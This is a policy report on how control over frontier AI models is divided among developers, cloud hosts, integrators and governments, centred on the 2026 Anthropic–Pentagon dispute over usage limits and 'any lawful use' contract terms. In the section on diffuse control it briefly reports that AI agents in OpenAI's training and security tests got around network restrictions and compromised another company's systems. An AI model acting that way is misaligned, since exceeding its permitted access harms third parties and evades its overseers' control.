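# Who controls frontier AI when governments depend on private developers

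## What control over a frontier model consists of

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A few private companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States, and governments now pay to use them for office work, logistics, intelligence analysis and warfare. These governments rarely own the models and often don't own the computers that run them. The company that trained a model (the frontier developer) keeps ownership of it, other firms may own the computers, and all these firms may be subject to the laws of a different government from the one using the model. Each of these parties has a different kind of control over the model.

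### Weights, training and custody

A frontier model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine its output for a given input. To train it, the developer starts with random weights and runs text and other data through the model on thousands of specialised chips. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's prediction of the next word or piece of a word. Later rounds of training shape which requests the model carries out, which it declines, and how it responds. Training is very expensive, but the resulting files fit on ordinary storage drives, and anyone with access can copy them.

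Running the model means loading the weights into the memory of a group of chips and computing an answer to each request. A single request takes far less computing than training, although a service with millions of users can fill data centres. Running the model does not change the weights, so anyone who holds a copy and has enough chips can keep running it without the developer's help. Custody means physical possession of a working copy, and it can be separate from ownership. For example, a developer may own weights that are stored on a customer's machine it cannot reach, while the customer has no right to copy or alter them.

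Most customers have hosted access to a model rather than custody of it. They send requests over a network to a data centre where the developer or a cloud company runs the model. The host can log the traffic, filter it, swap one model for another or close the account. Armies and intelligence agencies often want the model inside their own closed networks. Suppliers can install it there in several ways, which differ in how much control the supplier keeps. Developers keep the least control over open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and the developer cannot recall the copies.

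### From chip maker to government user

An official who uses a frontier model depends on several companies. Chip makers such as Nvidia supply the processors, and data-centre owners install them and secure the electricity. The developer trains the model on computing capacity that it rents or owns, at a scale that ties it to its suppliers for years. The news site The Information estimated that Anthropic's computing agreements in the eleven months to August 2026 were worth up to $517 billion, and *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate as a reason why the company can hardly slow down. A cloud company then hosts the model, and an integrator builds it into software that an agency already uses. The best-known integrator is Palantir, a data-analysis company with long experience of defence work.

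The arrangement that brought Anthropic's model Claude into US national security work included all of the later links in the chain. Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that intelligence and defence agencies would get access to Claude through Palantir's AI Platform, hosted on Amazon Web Services. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that firms that had already mastered the government's contracting requirements had a commercial head start. A developer without that experience could benefit from it by partnering with an integrator.

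A developer that supplies its model through other companies deals less directly with the government customer. The Pentagon used Claude through partners' platforms, and the partners were the ones who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. Other defence contractors built Claude into their own products. Under such arrangements, the developer's terms apply to the military only through another company's contract, and an agency that wants to remove the model must first find every product that contains it.

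One company can occupy several links in the chain. Google designs chips, trains models and runs a cloud. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight suppliers to put AI on its classified networks. It described all eight as frontier AI companies, but they occupy different links. Nvidia is known chiefly for chips; Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle run clouds; and OpenAI, Google, Reflection and SpaceX (the owner of xAI) train models.

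States are also part of the chain, because every link is subject to some state's law. A producer state is a state whose law governs a frontier developer, while a dependent state must obtain frontier models from abroad. The United States is the clearest example of a producer state, but its armed forces still depend on private suppliers.

### How US agencies came to depend on developers

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models dedicated to national security users. The Pentagon's security agency spent eighteen months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for Top Secret work. In June 2025 the company gained the highest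 cloud-security authorisations for unclassified information.

In July 2025 the Pentagon made a broader purchase, signing agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) gave the purpose as "agentic AI workflows", meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The office was also supplying models through existing military systems, including Maven, the platform analysts use to sort intelligence data. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. According to the article, the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and those prototypes became the basis of the tools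 now on classified networks.

General use grew even faster. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal for its whole workforce that at first offered Google's Gemini for use with sensitive but unclassified data (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). Five months later, the Pentagon counted more than 1.3 million users.

Four developers had contracts with the Pentagon, but it had come to rely on one, Anthropic, for classified work. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, told reporters in September 2026 that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake regardless of the supplier, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. By then the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's model. The company had refused to drop two limits on military use, and in February 2026 the government designated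 it a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Litigation over the designation continues. A court in California ruled for Anthropic in August. In September the appeals court in Washington ruled against the company in a parallel case under a second statute, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

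Michael said about 90% of the work had already moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC story published in Spanish by Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon therefore ended the year less dependent on any single developer, but no less dependent on developers as a group.

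### Four powers

"Control" covers at least four different powers over a model in use, and different parties can hold them.

The plainest form of control is the power to refuse a model or stop supplying it. A developer can decline or end a contract, a cloud company can close an account, a data centre owner can refuse capacity, and a producer state can forbid an export. A government can also withhold a model from its own staff, as the US government did in February.

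Directing use means deciding what people may do with the model, which developers try to do through usage policies. The policy that covered the Pentagon's work with Claude was looser than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's answer is the "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government decide how to use the model, limited only by law.

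Changing a model's behaviour, through further training or through filters around the model, is a separate power from setting a usage policy, which binds the people who use it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. No rule prohibited the agency's use, but it needed Anthropic and its partners to adjust the system, which they did. The Pentagon has sought the same kind of adjustment by contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document that the government had released. OpenAI says that it rejected the clause and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours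 later. In either case, the Pentagon had to ask OpenAI for the change because it could not easily make it alone.

The last part of control is the power to replace a model with a newer one from the same developer or with a rival's. This power matters more for AI than for most equipment because the leading model changes every few months. A customer with custody can keep its copy for years but has no claim on the successor unless the contract gives it update rights. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude cannot be updated like conventional software, and that Anthropic must instead train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before it goes into service. Moving to a successor therefore requires the developer to build it and the customer to accept it.

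A party may have the legal right to exercise any of these powers without the practical ability, or the reverse. Anthropic had a contractual right to forbid certain uses of Claude Gov but no technical means of preventing them. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that the software recorded for each one. Conversely, a customer with custody of the weights can be physically able to copy or retrain them even if its licence prohibits this.

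OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deal for classified networks in which the model stays in the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates the safety filters, and its own security-cleared engineers are on hand. OpenAI can also end the contract if the government breaks the terms. If this description is accurate, OpenAI has some means of noticing a breach as well as the right to object to one.

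Control over a model begins with knowing how it is used. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A developer that cannot see how its customer uses a model lacks that information, and its other rights lose much of their value. International lawyers use a similar phrase, "effective control", more narrowly, for a test of when a state is responsible for the acts of a private group.

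### Five questions to ask of a lever

A lever is something one party can do to change what another party does with a model, such as ending a contract or blocking a shipment of chips. Levers that appear similar can differ greatly in strength, and asking five questions reveals most of the difference.

1. Who can use it? The answer should be a particular company or office. Where the military's contract is with an integrator, a right that seems to belong to the developer may need the integrator's cooperation.

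2. How fast does it work? When President Trump ordered agencies off Claude on 27 February 2026, the agency that runs the government's shared AI service announced an immediate suspension, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon allowed itself six months. It missed its end-of-August target because Claude sat inside several systems, according to the South Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. A lever that takes months cannot affect an operation that lasts days.

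3. What does it cost the party that uses it? For a developer the direct loss may be modest: $200 million over two years is small beside computing commitments in the hundreds of billions. Retaliation could cost far more. For a government the cost is the work of migration and perhaps a worse tool, and on that the evidence is thin. Michael told Vincent that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude. Another official said that twenty minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems, but blamed restrictions on the government's portal, where staff could not build agents.

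4. How easily can the other side evade it? A ban on certain uses is easy to evade if nobody outside can see the use. A refusal to sell is easy to evade if a competitor will sell instead, and OpenAI reached its classified agreement with the Pentagon on the very day that the government broke with Anthropic.

5. Has anyone used it? Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a power to stop that nobody has exercised or tested as "a claim, not a fact". That is a good rule for technical stops, which may simply fail. It is a little too strict for legal and commercial ones, since a threat can work without anyone carrying it out. In those cases the thing to look for is whether the other side gave way.

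## Four views of who is in control

Four views of who controls frontier AI recur in the disputes of 2026. Some people believe the government has final control, because it commands law and force. Others believe the developer does, because it decides what a model will do and who gets it. Rosenbacke and colleagues think nobody does, because no one controls the whole chain. To people in countries without a frontier developer, the few states that have one appear to be in control. Most of these people also have an opinion about who should be in control, and they often mix it with their view of who is. Contracts and court rulings can help answer only the question of who is in control.

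### The government has the last word

Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, put this view most bluntly on 27 February 2026, the day he broke with Anthropic. He wrote that his department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose", as Breaking Defense reported. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", a line that the newsletter Public Notice quoted to mock it. President Trump also complained, in a post that Tom's Hardware quoted, that a company was trying to dictate how the military fights.

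The "any lawful use" clause reflected the demand that a supplier add no limits of its own to those that Congress and the courts set. DW, citing people familiar with Hegseth's meeting with Anthropic, reported that he pressed this demand by threatening to cut the company out of government supply chains or to compel it to put government orders first.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, made a fuller argument in a brief to the appeals court in Washington and in two public statements. It argued that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, wrote that the terms of war belong with "those most accountable to the American people". Thayer also argued that a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational danger even if it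 never intends sabotage, because a commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work.

O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, added that fair dealing bars a company that sells to the defence establishment and markets itself as indispensable from then claiming the right to decide when the country may use its product. Thayer accepts that the company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

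The judges who upheld Anthropic's exclusion in September took a more limited position. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In the majority's view, the executive rather than a court should weigh the dangers of a supplier, but this does not settle whether the Pentagon can make the supplier's model do what it wants.

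The government view is strong as a claim about who should decide, at least where the law is clear and the courts stay open. Thayer accepts the second condition, agreeing with the California judge that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. The view is weaker as a description of who does decide, as its own supporters' statements show. Hegseth would have had no cause to complain of a veto if Anthropic had no power to obstruct him, and O'Neill described the case as a test of whether the government "remains in charge". The government could exclude Claude, but that did not get Hegseth what he had asked for, which was Claude without the two limits. He was left to look for other developers who would accept his terms.

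### The developer decides

Many people who think developers are in control wish they weren't. They argue first that training lets the developer shape which requests a model declines. According to Stanciuc, the appeals court noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

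These worries only partly support the developer view. The developer chooses a model's built-in restrictions but not its unpredictability, and if nobody can fully predict the model, the developer can't either. Some of the judges' concerns were therefore about a lack of control by anyone.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that military decisions are for the Department of War and not for private companies, in a statement issued the day before the break and quoted by DW. He defended only what Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) describes as "two exceptions we requested to the lawful use of our AI model", which covered mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company supported every other lawful use for national security.

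On the most favourable reading, Anthropic was deciding what to sell, as any supplier may, and leaving each operation to the customer. It named two categories in advance and asked for no say over anything outside them. But somebody must decide whether a particular operation falls into a category. The appeals court's opinion records a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an operation then under way overseas. In such a dispute, a limit on categories can become a say over operations, which is what Hegseth objected to.

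Two Democratic senators defended the limits. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter that called the Pentagon's threats "a chilling abuse of government power". *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), from Senator Coons's office, described the limits as "commonsense policies" that vast majorities of Americans support. If Coons is right about public opinion, the company's position is closer to what voters want than the secretary's is, which partly answers Thayer's argument about accountability. But public support is a better argument for Congress to write the limits into law than for leaving them to a company that could drop them next year.

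The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting the company from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer describes the institute's brief as the only one supporting the government. But someone can oppose the Pentagon punishing a supplier for refusing without believing that suppliers should decide how armies use AI.

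The broadest claim about corporate power predates this dispute. In "The Technopolar Moment", published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2021, Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that a few technology companies had taken over parts of society, the economy and national security that had long been "the exclusive preserve of the state". He cited the aftermath of the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as the latest proof. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he wrote that for nearly 400 years states had been the main actors in war and peace, in making and enforcing laws, and in controlling flows of information and goods. He explained the essay's title in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (2021): the emerging order is not unipolar, bipolar or multipolar, because big technology companies have become geopolitical actors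 themselves.

He did not think the companies were bound to win. GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* lists the three futures he sketched in 2021. In one, companies displaced governments as the main sovereigns of a global digital order. In another, a technology cold war let states take back control of a fragmented internet. In the third, a new order led by technology firms replaced the dominance of states.

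Bremmer returned to the subject in May 2025 with "The Technopolar Paradox". It opens with Ukraine's government in February 2022, about to lose its communications under Russian attack, and then introduces Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network (reproduced in TEW List's *The Clash of Governments and Big Tech*). Bremmer judged that the trends of 2021 had accelerated. He wrote that the big firms now exercised "a form of sovereignty over digital space and, increasingly, the physical world" (excerpted in The Living Library).

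Bremmer is mainly describing the world, although his subtitle, "The Frightening Fusion of Tech Power and State Power", shows that he does not welcome what he sees. The word "fusion" also complicates the simple version of the developer view, because when a company and a state have combined their power, there may be no good answer to which one is in charge. His best examples are firms that own and run a service, such as a social network or a satellite system. A developer that provides hosted access is in much the same position, but a developer whose weights sit on a classified network it cannot see does not run the service in that way. The technopolar thesis therefore applies only partly to frontier models.

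### Nobody holds the whole chain

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that frontier AI "has no single centre of control", because the chain from the model through computing power and applications to deployment crosses borders, and no organisation controls all of it. Different groups hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. Developers build the systems and make decisions about them. Independent evaluators can examine the systems and give warnings but cannot stop anything. Governments can regulate, but only within their own borders. Investors could put a price on the risk but more often reward speed.

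They attribute this to many small acts of delegation. Society relies on governments, governments on developers, and boards on executives, and at each step the person doing the work may know more than the person who asked for it. Competition makes this worse because a company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so one that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Each party can therefore act in good faith and still contribute to a pace that all of them consider unwise.

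Their main evidence is what happened at OpenAI between May and July 2026, when AI agents in internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of another company's systems. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. These events are a good reason to doubt that a developer always controls its own models, but they are much weaker evidence about who prevails when a developer and a government disagree.

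The claim that no one is in control is ambiguous. The same authors also write that developers, governments, investors and the organisations that deploy AI each hold "a lever the others do not". If so, no one directs the whole chain, but many parties may be able to block it. A cloud company, for example, can stop a user by closing an account, even though it cannot train the model or choose its purpose. Divided control would then make a model hard to steer but fairly easy to interrupt. However, if every link has a competitor ready to step in, a refusal stops very little. The authors' account of the race between developers fits this second case better.

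They recommend giving more people the power to refuse. They want a named owner for every consequential decision, an outside supervisor with the authority to halt certain actions, and published figures on how long each system took to build and how long it took to check. Militaries would keep a register of decisions for every programme that deploys frontier systems. A record's contents could be secret but its existence could not, and legislatures could enforce this through the budget. Hegseth, by contrast, wanted suppliers to have less power to refuse. Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, which gives them an interest in the remedy.

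### Producer states decide for everyone else

Most governments have no say in a dispute between Washington and an American company, but they will have to live with the result whoever wins. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that "whoever produces the frontier controls the frontier". It cites an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, showing that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. All fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from those two countries. In June 2026 a US export directive led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, which Woodward and Rogoyski take as proof that a producer state can end access within days, even for its allies.

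Their argument draws on the theory of "weaponized interdependence", which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out in the journal International Security in 2019. Farrell and Newman explained how shared networks could give a few states power over the rest. People had often hoped that these networks, along with trade, would restrain states by making them need one another.

The argument begins with the uneven growth of networks. A bank gains most from joining the messaging system that other banks already use, so traffic collects in a few hubs. Each hub lies within some state's jurisdiction. If that state has the laws and agencies to give orders to the hub's operator, it can monitor what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut an adversary off, which they call the chokepoint effect. A state that only uses the network can do neither.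 But coercion gives other states a reason to leave the network, and Woodward and Rogoyski add that repeated coercion makes them leave faster.

In AI, the hub is a handful of models and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. Hosted access makes both effects possible, because a foreign ministry's questions can pass through data centres under another state's law, and that state can order the service to end. However, a state should find it easier to leave this hub than a payments network. A bank needs the messaging system because other banks use it, whereas a ministry chooses a model because it is good, and concentration in AI comes largely from the cost of training. A state that finds a good enough substitute can therefore switch without first persuading everyone else to move.

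Satellite navigation shows how far states will go to escape this kind of dependence. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia, China and Europe together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems (GLONASS, BeiDou and Galileo). Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States.

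They also see limits to the power of producer states. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so cutting off foreign customers hurts them too. Both producer states also rely on foreign suppliers for advanced lithography (the machines that print circuits onto chips) and for manufacturing in Taiwan. Farrell now gives more weight to such limits. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, he summarises a later essay in which he and Newman argue that the United States must adapt to a world where other powers also have chokepoints. He mentions US secretary of state Marco Rubio's complaint that China had "cornered the market" in rare earths.

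These writers can hold that producer states have such power without believing they should. Woodward and Rogoyski treat it as a danger to be managed, and advise dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on infrastructure they control, keep open-weight models as a fallback and pool their efforts with neighbours. On their view, a producer state can also have this power without being able to direct a model. The US government could not get Anthropic to drop two limits at home, but a few months later it could deny the company's best models to the rest of the world.

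### Six questions of fact

The holders of the four views often have different powers in mind, so the views conflict less than they appear to. Hegseth wanted to direct how his staff used a model. Katsas and Rao worried about how the model would behave. Woodward and Rogoyski are concerned with the power to refuse supply. The views still lead to different expectations on six factual matters.

The first question is whether use terms bind a government customer. If a developer can detect a breach and end the service over it, that supports the developer view. The government view is stronger if officials can insist on any lawful use, or can ignore a limit without anyone outside noticing. Terms that reach the military only through an integrator, and that nobody can check, would fit the account of Rosenbacke and colleagues.

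The government view also holds only if refusal is costly. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In its request for a rehearing, it argued that the ruling puts other companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Law360 reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If that risk makes developers comply, the government has the final say without touching a model, but a developer that can refuse, bear the loss and keep growing has real control. The law remains unsettled, and Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

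Control depends heavily on who can change a model after delivery. A customer that cannot retrain its copy must ask the developer for every change, so the developer keeps influence even over a system it cannot see. A government that can retrain its copy and replace the filters itself needs the developer far less. If a change requires the developer, the cloud company and the customer to act together, none of them controls it alone.

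Control also includes the power to stop a release. A developer can hold back its own model, which is the simplest evidence for the developer view. If a producer state can order the developer to do so, the state has the stronger power, which supports both the government view and the producer-state view. If a rival abroad releases an equivalent model, or the weights are already public, neither the developer nor the state can do much, and the best description is that nobody can stop it.

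Control of computing power could give almost any party the advantage. Woodward and Rogoyski are right if two states can decide who gets chips and data centres. If the private owners of data centres can turn a developer away, companies hold the power, though perhaps not the ones that train the models. Dependence on foreign factories and machines would weaken every claim to sole control, including those of the producer states.

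The remaining question, who can do without whom, affects all the others because a threat to walk away works only for a party that can manage without the other. A military that can replace a developer within months, with a model that is good enough, has the final say over that developer. A developer that can easily do without the military's money is similarly free to walk away. A dependent state that can run a capable open-weight model on its own machines has less to fear from Washington or Beijing. If the military, the developer and the cloud company each need the others for years at a time, Rosenbacke and colleagues are closest to the truth.

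## Contract terms on what a government may do with a model

A usage policy binds a customer only because the customer accepted it as part of a contract, and only to the extent that the contract provides. For a government agency, that extent depends on how the agency bought the model.

### How a usage policy binds a government customer

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that contractors routinely restrict what the government may do with their products. Much of the commentary on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon treated such restrictions as new. When an agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the seller's standard terms are the starting point, and federal rules limit how much more the agency can demand than other customers get.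 An agency that adds an AI feature to its existing office software usually takes the terms of the old licence.

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four developers were "other transactions", which are used for research and prototypes and are not covered by the main federal purchasing rules. These agreements have almost no default terms, so Anthropic could ask for limits on use, which the Pentagon could reject.

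Palantir, an integrator, brought Claude onto the classified networks. Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that when an integrator is involved, rights and restrictions may be spread over several agreements with different remedies. If an officer used Claude for something the policy prohibited, the integrator might be the party in breach of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic would then have a claim against a business partner that had its own reasons not to upset the Pentagon.

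A company must also learn of a breach before it can enforce the contract. A company that hosts a model can check its logs, but Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's military usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic would have had to learn of a breach from the integrator, a journalist, a whistleblower or the Pentagon itself.

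A developer has only slow remedies if the government breaks the contract's limits on use. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute with the government must usually keep working and claim compensation later. The law behind this process does not cover other transaction agreements, so under those a developer has only the remedies it negotiated. It may have the right to end the agreement, but by then the prohibited use has happened, and ending the agreement stops the permitted uses too. The government may also override that right in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic told commanders to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

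### From GenAI.mil to the ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed extending Claude's use to GenAI.mil, the portal for the whole defence workforce. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

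Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare because it thought Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave. That objection might disappear as models improve. It objected to surveillance because it believed that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A promise to obey the law could not resolve this second objection, because Anthropic thought the law was out of date.

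The two sides met on 4 December. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the department "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the two limits. This was his basis for writing in a 2 March 2026 memo that the company had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policies.

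Both sides may have been describing the same offer, a procedure for making exceptions to Anthropic's limits. Anthropic saw the procedure as making its limits more flexible, but for a commander it could mean phoning a company in the middle of an operation. A flat ban would have been stricter, but it would have left Anthropic with fewer decisions to make.

Hegseth soon turned the Pentagon's demand of Anthropic into a rule for every supplier. In a strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, he gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this second instruction could reasonably cover a supplier's technical filters as well as its contract terms. The memo also has a sentence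 on priorities: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means making a model behave as people intend.)

After that, Michael could hardly grant Anthropic an exception without departing from the secretary's written order. He and Anthropic's Dario Amodei still exchanged draft contract language by email. On 15 January Amodei wrote that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

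The government's best argument was about reliability. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) rejects the sanctions that followed but accepts that a supplier able to restrict uses during an operation creates a single point of failure. Michael also argued on principle that no single company should control "the rules and the policies of the United States military" (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). In his emails, he had asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of lawful use.

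Anthropic replied that its two limits had not affected a single government mission. They had applied for as long as the Pentagon had used Claude, and the Pentagon had known about them when it signed the 2025 agreement. This is a good answer to the claim that the limits were already doing harm, but a weaker one to concerns about the next war, since the Pentagon was about to use AI for many more purposes.

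Michael cited one incident, complaining that during active operations Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use of Claude that the terms plainly allowed. The evidence was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a company that supplied the Pentagon with operational software. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude was capable of the task, or that the use was legal or moral. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the break that the company had no objection to it. The incident is poor evidence of a veto, but it shows that a developer that cannot see into a classified network can still learn enough about a use to question it, and that the question can alarm the customer.

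Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on defence orders, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

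Amodei refused publicly on the Thursday, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. President Trump announced a government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline. Yet on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here", so the two sides may have been much closer on the wording than they appeared in public.

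### What the other developers accepted

Anthropic's rival xAI had agreed before the deadline to let the Pentagon use Grok in classified systems, according to an Axios report of 23 February cited in a July letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) to Hegseth. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted terms similar to "any lawful purpose". No text of xAI's agreement is public, and Warren asked in her letter how it differs from the later ones.

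OpenAI has published the most of its contract terms. It signed its classified agreement on 27 February and released extracts the next day. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law, operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI lists three "red lines": Anthropic's two, and a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. But the contract language ties them to existing rules. The model may not direct autonomous weapons on its own if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also may not be used for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as judged by existing surveillance law.

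On 2 March OpenAI added two terms. The first bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon accepts that this rules out deliberately tracking them with commercially bought personal data. The second bars the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, from using OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

Google followed with a classified contract in late April. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* relays The Information's account of it, which came from an anonymous source. The contract reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". It includes a statement against using the system for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Tom's Hardware reports that it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. According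 to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google must also help adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the wording on surveillance and weapons "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", and he is probably right if the reported terms are accurate.

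A supplier that cannot veto how a government uses its general model can still decline to build a particular weapon. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

By 1 May the Pentagon had eight suppliers for its classified networks, all on terms allowing "lawful operational use". Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing else about the contracts. She requested the full text and asked whether any of the eight had received narrower language that the Pentagon had refused to offer Anthropic. She also cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give up its limits.

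The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, tried to extend the same principle to civilian government. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause released in March, would have given agencies an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract and overridden the supplier's commercial terms. Under the clause, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies, although the supplier would not have had to retrain the model.

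The draft also made the contractor responsible for the AI developer's compliance. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person business selling a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. That business would have to certify that its AI supplier met every provision, even though its only agreement with the supplier was a click-through form it could not negotiate.

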